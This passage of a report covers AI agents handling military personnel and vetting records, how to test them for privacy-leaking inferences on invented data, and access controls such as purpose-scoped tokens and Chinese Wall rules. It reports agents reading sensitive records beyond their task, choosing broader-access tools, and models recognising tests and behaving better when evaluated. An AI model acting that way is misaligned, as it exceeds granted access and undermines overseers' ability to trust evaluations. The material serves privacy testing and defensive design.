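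Intelligence agencies had intercepted emails between Hasan and a radical cleric a year before the Fort Hood attack. The Army's final review said unclear policy had impeded the sharing of such information with the Army, according to Government Executive's *Review finds information-sharing marred response to Fort Hood attack* (2010). The Navy Yard reviewers disagreed, saying that Army commanders had heard about the emails but the messages seemed non-threatening at the time. If they are right, the failure was partly a misjudgement of the emails.

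Hasan's personnel file would not have corrected that judgement. Colleagues had seen his growing extremism, and two called him a "ticking time bomb", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *"Ticking Time Bomb" Fort Hood Massacre Could Have Been Prevented*. But his evaluations "sanitized" his extremism into "praiseworthy research on counterterrorism", according to a Senate report quoted in Government Executive's *Senate probe finds gaps persist in preventing domestic attacks* (2011). An AI agent that read those evaluations beside the emails might well have concluded that he was writing to the cleric for his research.

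### The case for joining the records

Reviewers of a shooting know the outcome, so they can easily overrate the warning signs. A trial that the Navy Yard reviewers described is better evidence. The Army ran an automated records check on 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, and found unreported derogatory information about 731 of them, or 22%. For 99 people, about 3% of the sample, the information was serious, such as domestic abuse or drug abuse. The Army revoked the clearances of 55 of them and suspended the access of the other 44.

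The older system had missed these people partly because it relied on them to report themselves. The department received about 45,000 reports a year about people with clearances, and most were based on information the person had volunteered. Supervisors often kept quiet because they did not want to ruin a career over something minor. An automated check of disciplinary records does not depend on a supervisor's willingness to report. This is probably the best argument for letting software read such records directly, and it applies to AI agents too.

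Joining records can also help the person they describe. A sergeant's debts may look reckless in a credit file alone, but a record of a child's long illness may suggest they came from bad luck. Officials who decide on clearances have to consider mitigating facts, which may be in another office's records.

The government's broader argument for combining records is financial. *EO 14243* (Trump, 2025) directed agency heads to give federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records in order to find waste, fraud and abuse. This includes sharing and consolidating records within and between agencies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025). The reasoning is sound but limited. Many frauds, such as a travel claim for a week when the traveller was on leave, are visible only when someone compares two sets of records.

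POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, objects that the order goes against good data-security practice and helps the administration deport people while weakening privacy. Separate databases limit what one thief or one careless official can obtain, so combining them adds risk even when the purpose is good. *H.R. 6749*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would write the order into law.

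The order is a weak justification for giving a general office agent access to personnel records. Its access clause is tied to waste, fraud and abuse, which a scheduling agent doesn't look for. An executive order also can't override the Privacy Act. The department's 2026 AI strategy also contains orders to open up data, but for a much vaguer purpose.

### How an authorised programme works

Continuous vetting has a legal basis in Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information and has, since 2008, made everyone eligible for that access subject to continuous evaluation. The director of national intelligence sets the standards, according to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*. The people being vetted know about it through requirements such as the new questionnaire and signed releases that contractor employees must submit every five years.

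Insider-threat programmes follow a presidential policy issued in November 2012, after the soldier Chelsea Manning gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The policy requires agencies to bring threat-related information together for central analysis and to monitor the use of classified networks, while protecting employees' privacy and civil liberties. After the Navy Yard shooting, the reviewers proposed a central team of specialists in law enforcement, mental health, personnel, security and law. The department created it, and the team is now part of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

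DCSA also runs most background investigations. It used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years, but in June 2026 it replaced nearly all of those routine checks with continuous vetting. Agencies had by then enrolled 78% of the government's vetted workforce, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

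Software searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records, according to CDO Magazine's *DCSA to Harness AI for Federal Vetting Expansion* (2024). A match produces an alert that only prompts someone to look. If the matter needs resolving, investigators collect the facts and an adjudicator judges them against 13 national guidelines. DCSA may then work with the person to fix the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance, as Biometric Update describes.

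Under Executive Order 12968, someone who loses a clearance can challenge the decision. The agency normally has to explain its reasons in writing and, on request, provide the documents behind them as far as disclosure law allows. The person can hire a lawyer, reply in writing, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The order also forbids officials to count mental health counselling alone against anyone.

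These protections have limits. The same order requires any doubt to be resolved in favour of national security, so the person can lose on evidence that would not convince a court. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), judges have mostly declined to review whether such a decision was right.

The right to reply also comes late, because it applies to a denial or revocation, not to an alert. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can stop a contractor's employee from moving to a new contract or programme, and that industry has no reliable timeline for when alerts will be resolved. A person can miss a job over an alert that turns out not to matter.

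### False alarms and outcomes

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems about three years earlier for people in high-risk positions and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk ones, according to an earlier issue of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter, which would be four or five in a unit of 400.

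An alert is "actionable" if its information was new and somebody needs to review it, whether or not the person did anything wrong. The public figures do not show how many alerts named the wrong person or ended in a revocation. The Department of Homeland Security gives the most detail. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026, took 13 days on average to review them, and rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. A low-risk alert may still be accurate, for example if it reports a small debt.

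The Army trial gives a rough idea of how many alerts matter. Of the 731 people with unreported derogatory information, 14% had something serious enough for them to lose their access. The published results do not show how many of the other 2,639 people had problems that the databases missed. A search for future killers would do far worse than a search for debts, because so few people become killers.

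Reviewers may also be falling behind, and a backlog makes automation attractive. *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in mid-2025. The quarterly number has since fallen, but DCSA's stock of alerts that needed further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

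### AI in vetting

Officials have described their plans for AI only in general terms. At a conference in June 2026, Mark Nehmer, who works on analytics and innovation at DCSA, said that AI could cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours, but he did not name the systems. The agency wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then give a human a package of evidence, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026).

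The insider-threat centre has similar plans. Its director, James Shappell, told a webinar that DCSA was combining its data and matching them to two published questionnaires for assessing the risk of violence and terrorism, MeriTalk reports. AI would help sort the warning signs so that a human analyst sees the important ones sooner. Using established questionnaires is sensible because other people can check what the system is looking for.

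A related project uses AI to examine the Chinese connections of professors with Pentagon funding. Experts warn that AI may misunderstand research partnerships and so hide real espionage, unless humans make the final judgement (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*).

A service called eVetting already automates vetting decisions in simpler cases, and 34 agencies used it to make more than 102,000 favourable decisions in 2025. Published descriptions of the service refer to business rules, so it may not use a language model. Automating approvals is less dangerous to the individual than automating refusals, although a wrong approval can still endanger other people.

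### Whether a vetting agent would have the same safeguards

What separates an authorised file from an accidental one is a stated purpose, a named reader, a standard of evidence and a right of reply. A general office agent can draw the same conclusion from the same records without any of these. A vetting agent would inherit some of them from the programme it works for:

| Safeguard | Vetting by people | General office agent | Vetting agent |
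|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Deciding whether someone can be trusted with access | Scheduling or other office work | The same as for people, if nobody reuses the file |
| Named reader | Investigators and adjudicators | Whoever asks the question | An adjudicator, who may see only what the agent selected |
| Standard of evidence | National guidelines, including mitigating facts | None | The guidelines for the final decision, but perhaps nothing for the small ones |
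| Right of reply | Written reasons and an appeal | None | The same for a revocation, but probably not for the small decisions |

The difficulty is in the small decisions an agent makes when it combines records. To prepare a package about a sergeant's debts, an agent might decide that two addresses belong to the same person, that a late payment is recent enough to matter and that a letter from a hospital is irrelevant. The adjudicator then judges the debt without seeing the letter. If an agent makes 20 such decisions about each person, gets each one right 98% of the time and makes its errors independently, about a third of the packages will contain at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, but an adjudicator reading a tidy summary has little chance of finding the others.

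The sergeant would have the same problem. Written reasons for a revocation would presumably include the debt, and the sergeant could reply with the hospital letter, but the reasons might not include the fact that software had linked the two addresses. DCSA could reduce this risk by recording each small decision and the evidence for it, and giving both the adjudicator and the person under review access to that record. It has not said publicly whether it does so.

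Files combined for vetting could also come to be used for other purposes. A complete file on every officer would be useful for choosing commanders, planning assignments and settling complaints, and each new use would seem efficient. An agent permitted to read that file for vetting should not be available for other work, because the next user would get the combined records without the rules that justified combining them.

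Suppose a scheduling agent, while looking for free dates, comes across arrests, a punishment and reports of hearing voices in one person's records. After the Navy Yard shooting, it would be difficult to defend an office that ignored them. But the agent should not send its own conclusion to the person's commander. It would be better for a human to check the records and, if they are worrying, refer them to the insider-threat programme without the agent's diagnosis. Specialists with the authority to assess the records can then begin with what happened instead of what the agent guessed.

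## Testing an agent before it is given access

Reviewers who estimate what can be inferred from combined records have to guess how an agent will weigh them. A test replaces some of those guesses with observations. A security or privacy office should test the same model, instructions and tools that it plans to deploy, but on invented records, because an agent that made correct inferences from real ones would be compiling dossiers on real people. Testers also know the facts behind invented records, so they can check the agent's inferences. Checking whether an agent was right about an affair in a real unit would require investigating the couple.

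### Building a fictional workforce

The office first writes a hidden master record of what happens to each fictional person, then derives the leave, travel, pay and appointment entries from it. If a captain has a knee operation on 3 March in the master record, the derived entries include a hospital appointment, two weeks of leave and a cancelled trip. Generating each system's entries separately would lose the overlap between leave and appointments.

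Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) created fictional workplace email this way in *WinSyn*. They expanded a short account of a project into tasks and daily diaries, then wrote the emails from the diaries. The agents being tested saw only the emails, while the correct answers came from the diaries. The researchers did not let simulated employees interact freely, because the story could go off course and the correct answers would be uncertain. Even with a plan, the models that wrote the data made mistakes, such as referring to events that had not happened yet, so the researchers added checks at every stage.

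In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer describe an earlier fictional workforce they built for DARPA, the US defence research agency. It produced 500 days of computer logs in which one event led to another. For example, layoffs lowered the job satisfaction of the remaining staff, who then became less punctual. They warn that synthetic data is realistic only in the ways its designers specify and test.

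For a scheduling agent, the important patterns probably include how leave clusters around school holidays, how many people have recurring appointments and how often trips are cancelled. An office can measure these in its real systems without copying anyone's record. The test data should also include ordinary flaws, such as the duplicate names and inconsistent terms in the fictional company of about 1,000 employees in *VizCopilot* (2025). For example, including two Captain Smiths would test whether the agent attributes one officer's appointments to the other.

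### Planting facts and decoys

The office then plants compromising facts of each type it wants to protect. It must take several records together to reveal each fact. To check this, a colleague who has not seen the master record can try to guess the fact from each record alone and then from all of them. If one record is enough, the case does not test whether the agent combines records. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* used language models for this kind of check, and people who reviewed 30% of the cases agreed with the models 94% of the time.

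Each planted fact needs matched decoys, in which the same clues have a different cause. A decoy for the lieutenant colonel with cancer could be an officer who takes a child to a specialist. In some decoys, another record should reveal the real cause, such as a travel claim that lists the child as a passenger. In others, the entries should match the true case exactly, so that only the master record differs. The entries alone can't show which officer has cancer, so the agent should either draw no conclusion or say how uncertain it is. An agent that reports cancer in both cases is guessing, even though one of its answers is correct.

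The ratio of decoys to true cases affects how accurate the agent looks. Suppose it reports an illness in 80% of true cases and 20% of decoys. With equal numbers of each, 80% of its reports are correct. With nine decoys for every true case, which may be closer to a real unit, only 31% are correct (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9 × 0.2)). The office should record the two rates separately and use them to recalculate the share of correct reports for the mix it expects.

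The test also needs a control set of the same people without the planted clues. *InferPriv* uses such a control because a model that guesses at secrets will sometimes name the right one by chance. If the model guesses "cancer" for 20% of the officers with the clues and 4% of the same officers without them, the clues account for 16 of those 20 percentage points.

### Three ways of asking

The office runs every case under three conditions:

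| Condition | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Find two days in spring when six officers can all attend | What the agent reads and infers unprompted |
| Ordinary task with an incidental reason to look further | Find the two days, and explain why the last two dates fell through | Whether a routine follow-up leads it to the secret |
| Direct request | Find out whether the lieutenant colonel is ill | Whether it refuses, and whether it can infer the fact if it does not |

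Each run should start in a new session with the agent's memory cleared, so that an answer from one condition can't carry over to another. If the deployed agent will have memory, the office should add a separate series of runs with memory switched on.

An agent's refusal of the direct request is only weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary work. The agent refuses because it recognises an improper question, and a request for two free days does not contain one. When handling that request, the agent may still read the same records, reach the same conclusion and let it shape the answer.

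*InferPriv* measured a similar gap between naming a private fact and revealing it. Models wrote routine messages for invented users whose records suggested a private fact, such as diabetes or financial trouble. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the fact. But when a second model read five of its messages for each case and made three guesses from each message, it identified the fact in 25% of cases, after subtracting the control. For example, a message for a diabetic traveller might ask the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

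If the agent refuses, the office also cannot tell what the agent can infer. To find out, the office can repeat the direct request with instructions that authorise an investigation of the fictional officer.

### What to score

**Records read beyond the task.** Before any run, the office should fix a list of the records necessary for each task, as in the inventory. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) listed an item only if the agent could not complete the task without it, so they left out items that were merely useful for confirmation. They recommend that in a real workplace the owner of the work set this list with a privacy reviewer or similar expert. The office can then check the log of tool calls for anything else the agent received. In tests on 1,182 invented cases, the ten models received sensitive data they did not need 7% to 52% of the time.

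To check for sensitive conclusions, the office should look for the planted fact in the final answer and in any working notes it can obtain. Lahjouji and Colaco would also check database queries, stored memory and messages to other agents. A second reader, human or model, should then try to guess the fact from the output alone, as in *InferPriv*.

When the task is finished, the office can switch off the agent's tools and ask it about the secret. Zhang and colleagues did this and obtained the secret in 17% to 58% of cases. In an average of 13% of cases, the agent disclosed the secret although the log showed no excess reading, so checking the log alone would have missed these disclosures. This question is a stress test, so its results belong in a separate column from the ordinary answers.

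To score correctness, the office records whether each conclusion was about a true case or a decoy and how confident the agent was. A wrong conclusion about a decoy counts as a failure, even though it reveals no real secret.

A test should measure how often the agent completes its legitimate task, because an agent can avoid leaking information simply by doing nothing. The smallest model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had the lowest rate of excess reading but completed only 54% of its tasks. When they counted only completed tasks, the rate of excess reading rose for all ten models.

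A language model can score most of the output, but people should check a sample. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, human reviewers agreed with a model's scores for task completion and leakage about 90% of the time. The sample should include many runs that the model scored as clean, because missed failures make an agent look safer than it is. The office should set its pass marks before it sees any results.

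### What 300 clean runs prove

If an agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. This is the highest failure rate consistent with *n* passes and no failures, at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in 10,000 sessions a day |
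|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that passes 300 runs could still fail about 100 times a day. This is an upper limit, and the true rate might be zero. It also assumes that live sessions resemble the test. Every run with a planted fact gives the agent something to find, but most real sessions probably would not. If only one session in fifty involves somebody with a secret the agent could infer, the limit falls to about two correct exposures a day. False conclusions about everyone else would add to that number, and the decoys test for those.

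The calculation also applies separately to each type of case. If the office divides 300 runs equally among five types of secret, each type gets 60 runs and a limit of 4.9%. The calculation applies separately to each of the three conditions too, so an office that wants a 1% limit for ordinary tasks needs 300 runs of ordinary tasks.

Repeating one scenario cannot replace writing new ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that some results AI developers publish come from repeated attempts at a single task, which do not count as independent trials. If an office runs ten scenarios 30 times each and the agent behaves the same way every time a scenario is repeated, the 300 runs in effect count as only ten. Even if the agent passes all ten, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

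Drug researchers have the same difficulty when they observe no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the scoring catches only 80% of an agent's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 runs with no detected failures is 1.2% instead of 1%.

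No practical number of ordinary runs is enough to test for very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues for tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's examples, an unsafe system fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. Passing that test once is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test where the unsafe system fails one time in a thousand and the safe one half as often. This is a good reason to include the incidental follow-up and the direct request. They help show what kind of agent the office has, but only the ordinary tasks can show how often it fails in ordinary use.

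The office must also choose the number of runs in advance. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs of a test. If the office restarts the test after each failure without fixing the agent, the agent has about an even chance of passing within 14 rounds.

If the office does correct the agent as it goes, it may care more about the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. A standard estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. For example, six such kinds in 300 runs suggest a 2% chance that the next run will reveal a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the tester checks it, so the office can stop testing when the limit is low enough. The paper also extends the method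 to imperfect automated scoring and to test tasks that differ from real ones.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. When one record of each kind was compared, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each commercial developer's range, the newest model was best at telling the two apart.

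Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 at OpenAI to distinguish tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not their outputs stated that they were being tested, and an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. For a personnel agent, the direct request is probably the easiest condition to recognise, which is another reason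 not to rely on a refusal.

Williams and colleagues reduced the problem by removing identifying details from real conversations and having a new model write the next reply. The detector then labelled these runs as tests at a rate much closer to its rate for real traffic. An office could similarly collect requests that staff have sent to clerks, change the names and dates, and give them to an agent that has only the fictional records. The office could then ask a separate model to tell the test sessions from real office work, and rewrite the tests that the model identifies.

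### Artificial data and later changes

A test on invented data covers only the patterns its designers thought of. Glasser and Lindauer found such data useful for confirming that a system detects a defined pattern, but not for discovering which patterns matter in real life. If the test data includes no secret that shows up in housing records, a clean result doesn't show how the agent would handle one.

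Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, instead inserted fictional activity into records of real people's computer use. This makes the background more realistic than invented data, but if the test uses real personnel records, the agent might uncover a real employee's illness. An office should try this only after the agent has passed tests on invented data, and only on a closed system with reviewers who are already entitled to see the records.

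The test setting can also differ from the live one without anyone noticing. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in particular ways after release. Most predictions were fairly close, but one was too low by a factor of 21, apparently because their test set-up did not match the live system. They also warn that new tools and data connections can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones.

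The office should therefore repeat the test when something changes:

- **A new model or new instructions:** repeat the whole test, even if the supplier describes the update as minor.
- **A new record system, a longer history, memory or access to another agent:** plant new facts that depend on the added information, because the old cases can't contain those combinations.
- **A new kind of task:** write a new list of the records it needs, and run new ordinary tasks with at least one incidental follow-up.
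- **No known change:** run a small set of ordinary tasks regularly, in case the supplier has altered the model without notice. If the failure rate has risen to 5%, 60 independent runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure.

Each full repeat of the test needs new cases as well as some old ones for comparison. People will have adjusted the agent after seeing where it failed last time, so it may do well on the old cases without being any safer on others.

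## Limiting what an agent can combine

When an office's records reveal too much together, the office can withhold some of them from the agent, control which ones it combines, or instruct it on how to behave. The measures below run roughly from strongest to weakest. Withholding is the strongest because the agent can't draw conclusions from a detail it never sees, such as the city a hospital is in. Instructions are the weakest because the agent still has the records.

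### Returning an answer instead of a record

The scheduling agent that inferred the lieutenant colonel's cancer needed to know when six officers were free, but not why they were busy at other times. An office can put a small, ordinary program between the agent and the record systems:

1. The agent sends the program six names and a range of dates.
2. The program looks up those people and dates in the leave, travel and appointment systems.
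3. It merges the entries, so that an absence no longer shows which system it came from.
4. It returns "available" or "unavailable" for each officer and day.

The agent never receives a leave type, a destination or an appointment.

The dates alone can still form a pattern. If the agent queries a whole year, the results will show that the lieutenant colonel is away from Thursday to Monday every third week. The program reveals less if it returns only the days when all six officers are free. But a user could get around that by querying all six officers and then the five without the lieutenant colonel. On any day that appears only in the second result, the lieutenant colonel alone is away. The program should therefore accept only groups that an organiser has registered in advance, reject groups that are nearly the same as an earlier one, and cover a few months at most.

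The agent must also lose access to the original records. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often choose a tool with broader access when a more limited one would do. An agent that has both the availability program and the leave calendar may open the calendar instead.

The program itself needs access to all three systems, so an intruder who took it over could read everything in them. It is still much easier to check than a language model, because an engineer can read its code and see every kind of answer it can return.

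The main drawback is inflexibility, since somebody has to write a new function for each type of question. If no day suits all six officers, the agent can't tell that one could move a dental check-up but another could not move chemotherapy. The program could label absences "fixed" or "movable", but a fixed absence every three weeks would again suggest medical treatment. It is better for the organiser to ask the officers.

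### Withholding or coarsening the key record

Some tasks need more than a yes-or-no answer. An agent that forecasts the travel budget, for example, needs costs and rough destinations. For these tasks, the office can find the key record, remove it or make it less precise, and recalculate what the remaining records reveal.

*Realizing Privacy-Preserving Features in Hippocratic Databases* describes one way to do this with "generalization hierarchies", which replace a value with a broader one. A trip could appear as a hotel, a city, a state or a country, depending on who needs it, and the budget agent might get only the state. Dates can also be made less precise. Monthly totals, for example, would hide the lieutenant colonel's three-week cycle and show only about three days of leave a month, which is unremarkable.

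Other fields may reveal one that the office has withheld. The US government sets travel allowances by locality, so the rate for a trip can narrow down the city, and a mileage claim gives the distance. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) addresses this by also hiding cells that would let a reader work out the protected one. To hide a destination, an office would probably have to hide the allowance rate and the mileage as well.

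That method hides individual cells, so readers keep most of the data. In personnel records, hiding the same field for everybody is usually safer, because a field left blank for only some people is itself a clue.

Withholding a field also hinders legitimate work. An agent that can't see destinations won't notice that two officers are driving separately to the same meeting. The study of blurred card payments found that coarsening protects people less as records accumulate, so the office should limit how many years of records the agent can read.

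### Permissions that end with the task

A purpose limit lets an agent read or combine records only for a stated task. The idea dates back to at least 2002, when Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues proposed in *Hippocratic Databases* that databases should be responsible for the privacy of the data they hold, much as doctors are under the Hippocratic Oath. In their design, as eWeek explained at the time, each piece of data carries a policy that specifies why the owner collected it, who may receive it and how long the owner may keep it.

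Researchers developed this into purpose-based access control. Each request includes a purpose, and the database returns only the data permitted for that purpose. It might return a bank account number for a payroll request but leave that field blank for a training request about the same person.

The weak point is establishing a query's real purpose. Some designs inferred it from the application that sent the query, reasonably assuming that payroll software was using the records for payroll. This inference fails for a general office agent, because the same application schedules meetings, checks budgets and writes appraisals.

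However, an agent receives its tasks as text, which other software can read before the agent starts. For the planning exercise, a purpose limit could work like this:

1. The organiser asks for two days in spring when six named officers can attend.
2. A service outside the agent turns the request into a permission to check the availability of those six people from March to May.
3. The service issues a token, a digital pass that the agent must present with each request.
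4. The record systems check the token every time and reject requests about anybody else or any other dates.
5. The token expires when the task ends, and the office deletes whatever the agent stored from the records.

The last step matters because an expired token does not remove a leave roster from the agent's memory.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends attaching an agent's permissions to its current task instead of to a lasting identity. Much of the technology for this exists. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* notes that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrow tokens, and it describes two newer specifications. Rich Authorization Requests allow a token to carry detailed conditions, where an older token might contain only "read travel". Transaction Tokens are meant to pass the original limits along when one agent hands work to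 another, so that the second agent does not gain extra authority.

The best measurements come from *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), which used 600 office tasks invented for a fictional company with six departments. Noyan weighted the 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, by risk. Compared with granting everything, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%.

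But 23% of the 100 test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, so some of the reduction in exposure came from blocking legitimate work. Noyan had set two targets in advance: fewer than 10% of tasks affected, and at least 90% precision in the permissions granted. No version met both. With Claude Haiku 4.5 predicting the permissions, only 11% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, but 42% received one they did not need.

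If an office gives its agent 200 tasks a day, a rate of 23% would mean that 46 of them failed or needed a person to approve more access. NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A purpose limit that causes frequent requests could therefore lead people to give the agent broad access again.

Overly coarse permissions were part of the problem. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants, and Noyan recommends splitting it by how sensitive the data are. A personnel office should split "read travel" in the same way, so that it can let an agent read the dates of trips without their destinations.

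The request can also be too broad. "Workforce planning" could justify reading almost anything, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Agents that run overnight without a request are even harder to limit. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which introduced the 600 tasks, leaves out fully autonomous agents because they have an identity but no job role to derive limits from. For such an agent, an official would have to write a standing purpose and review it regularly.

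Even a perfect purpose limit doesn't prevent the inference about the lieutenant colonel if the token lets the agent open the records themselves, because three months of records are enough to show four rounds of treatment. The limit does protect the other people in the headquarters, whose records the agent can no longer open.

NIST has recognised the difficulty but has not resolved it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists managing calendars as a possible use of agents. It asks how to determine the sensitivity of data "when aggregated by an agent", whether the user is authorised to see the combined answer, and how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo,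 2026), a notice for a conference talk in November. The project to demonstrate solutions was still being planned then, so an office can't yet adopt an official answer.

### Rules that depend on what the agent has already read

Ordinary permissions don't depend on what the agent has already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a mathematical model of an access rule that changes with each read. The rule comes from finance, where firms must keep one client's secrets from reaching another client's advisers.

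The Chinese Wall rule groups competing companies into conflict classes, such as banks and oil companies. Sandhu explains in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that a consultant may read about at most one company in each class. The consultant can start with any bank, but after reading about Bank A can't read about Bank B. The consultant can still read about one oil company. In *The Chinese Wall Policy*, Young gives the example of a lawyer who advises American Airlines. She might breach confidentiality by also advising United Airlines, but she could work for McDonald's.

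A personnel office could apply the same rule to kinds of record about one person. Each officer's travel destinations, medical appointments and pay deductions would form a conflict class. Once an agent had read the lieutenant colonel's destinations, the system would refuse it access to his or her appointments, but the agent could still read another officer's appointments. The system would need to record which kinds of record the agent has opened about each person, and keep that list for each user across sessions. Otherwise, a manager could ask about an officer's travel in the morning and appointments in the afternoon.

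A simpler version caps the number of kinds of record an agent may read about one person. With eight record systems, a cap of two still allows 28 pairs but blocks the other 219 of the 247 possible combinations of two or more. In the earlier unit of 400 people, an agent limited to two of the three records would put the chance of alcohol treatment at 29% to 38%, depending on which two it read, instead of 55%. That is a useful reduction, but a commander might still act on a 38% chance, so an office should also forbid pairs it knows to be revealing.

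History-based rules fit consultants better than schedulers. A consultant can do a whole job with one bank's files, but a scheduling agent needs the leave, travel and appointment records for the same officer. If it reads the leave and travel records and the system then blocks the appointments, it may choose a day when the officer is in hospital. The outcome also depends on the order in which the agent opens the records. These rules work better for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the necessary records in advance.

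A rule against combining permissions can block many legitimate tasks if it takes effect before the agent has used either permission. Noyan tested three rules against risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. Without the model that predicts what each task needs, the rules removed one permission from a pair whenever a department was allowed both. This blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions. Blocking one permission only after the agent had used the other should have avoided nearly all of these failures, but Noyan did not test this.

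A limit on records about one person would also miss the twelve linguists, because travel records alone reveal their shared destination. The office would need a second limit, on how many people's destinations an agent may read for one task.

### Dividing the records among several agents

An office can also give leave records to one agent and travel records to another, so that neither can compare them. This limits what an intruder gets from either agent. It stops working when their outputs are combined, whether by a third agent that receives both reports, a manager who reads them or, as in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, an attacker who questions the agents in turn.

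The designers of the Chinese Wall model faced the same problem with shared files. One consultant could read about Bank A and put that information in a note, which a consultant who had read about Bank B could then read. The original model prevented this by severely restricting what anyone could write. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) relaxed that restriction and instead let the conflicts of interest change as information moved, which created more barriers to access.

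One way to limit what an agent can combine is to label every output with the kinds of record used to produce it. An agent that reads a summary of someone's travel would then count as having read that person's travel records. The labels are hard to maintain once the summary is copied into an email or a slide. Labels also tend to accumulate, because a report based on five kinds of record carries all five labels even if it contains only a date.

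Splitting the work is more effective if each agent can return only a fixed answer, such as "available". But then an ordinary program could do the same job more cheaply and predictably.

### Telling the model what not to do

The easiest measure is to give the agent an instruction such as "Do not infer or mention anyone's health, debts or relationships". It takes effect immediately and may cover situations that nobody has written a rule for. But the agent can still read everything, and nothing forces it to comply. In the experiments, such instructions ranged from very effective to nearly useless, depending on the task.

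An instruction not to mention illness also doesn't stop an inferred illness from influencing the agent's recommendations. A specific instruction, such as "Do not mention the lieutenant colonel's treatment", itself reveals the treatment to the agent and to anyone who can read its instructions.

NIST judges that safeguards within the model are not yet sufficient by themselves for the security problems agents create. An office should include an instruction limiting what the agent combines, but it should grant only the access it would approve without that instruction.

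### When a refusal reveals the answer

A manager asks an agent whether any of an officer's absences are medical, and repeats the question for six officers. The agent answers "no" for five and says it can't discuss the sixth. The agent has followed its instructions, but its refusal reveals that the sixth officer is probably ill.

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) analysed this problem for databases that answer some questions and refuse others. The leak can be much less obvious than in the manager's case. Suppose a system refuses a question only when the answer would reveal somebody's exact number of sick days. A manager asks for the total for three officers and gets 15. The manager then asks for the largest of the three numbers, and the system refuses.

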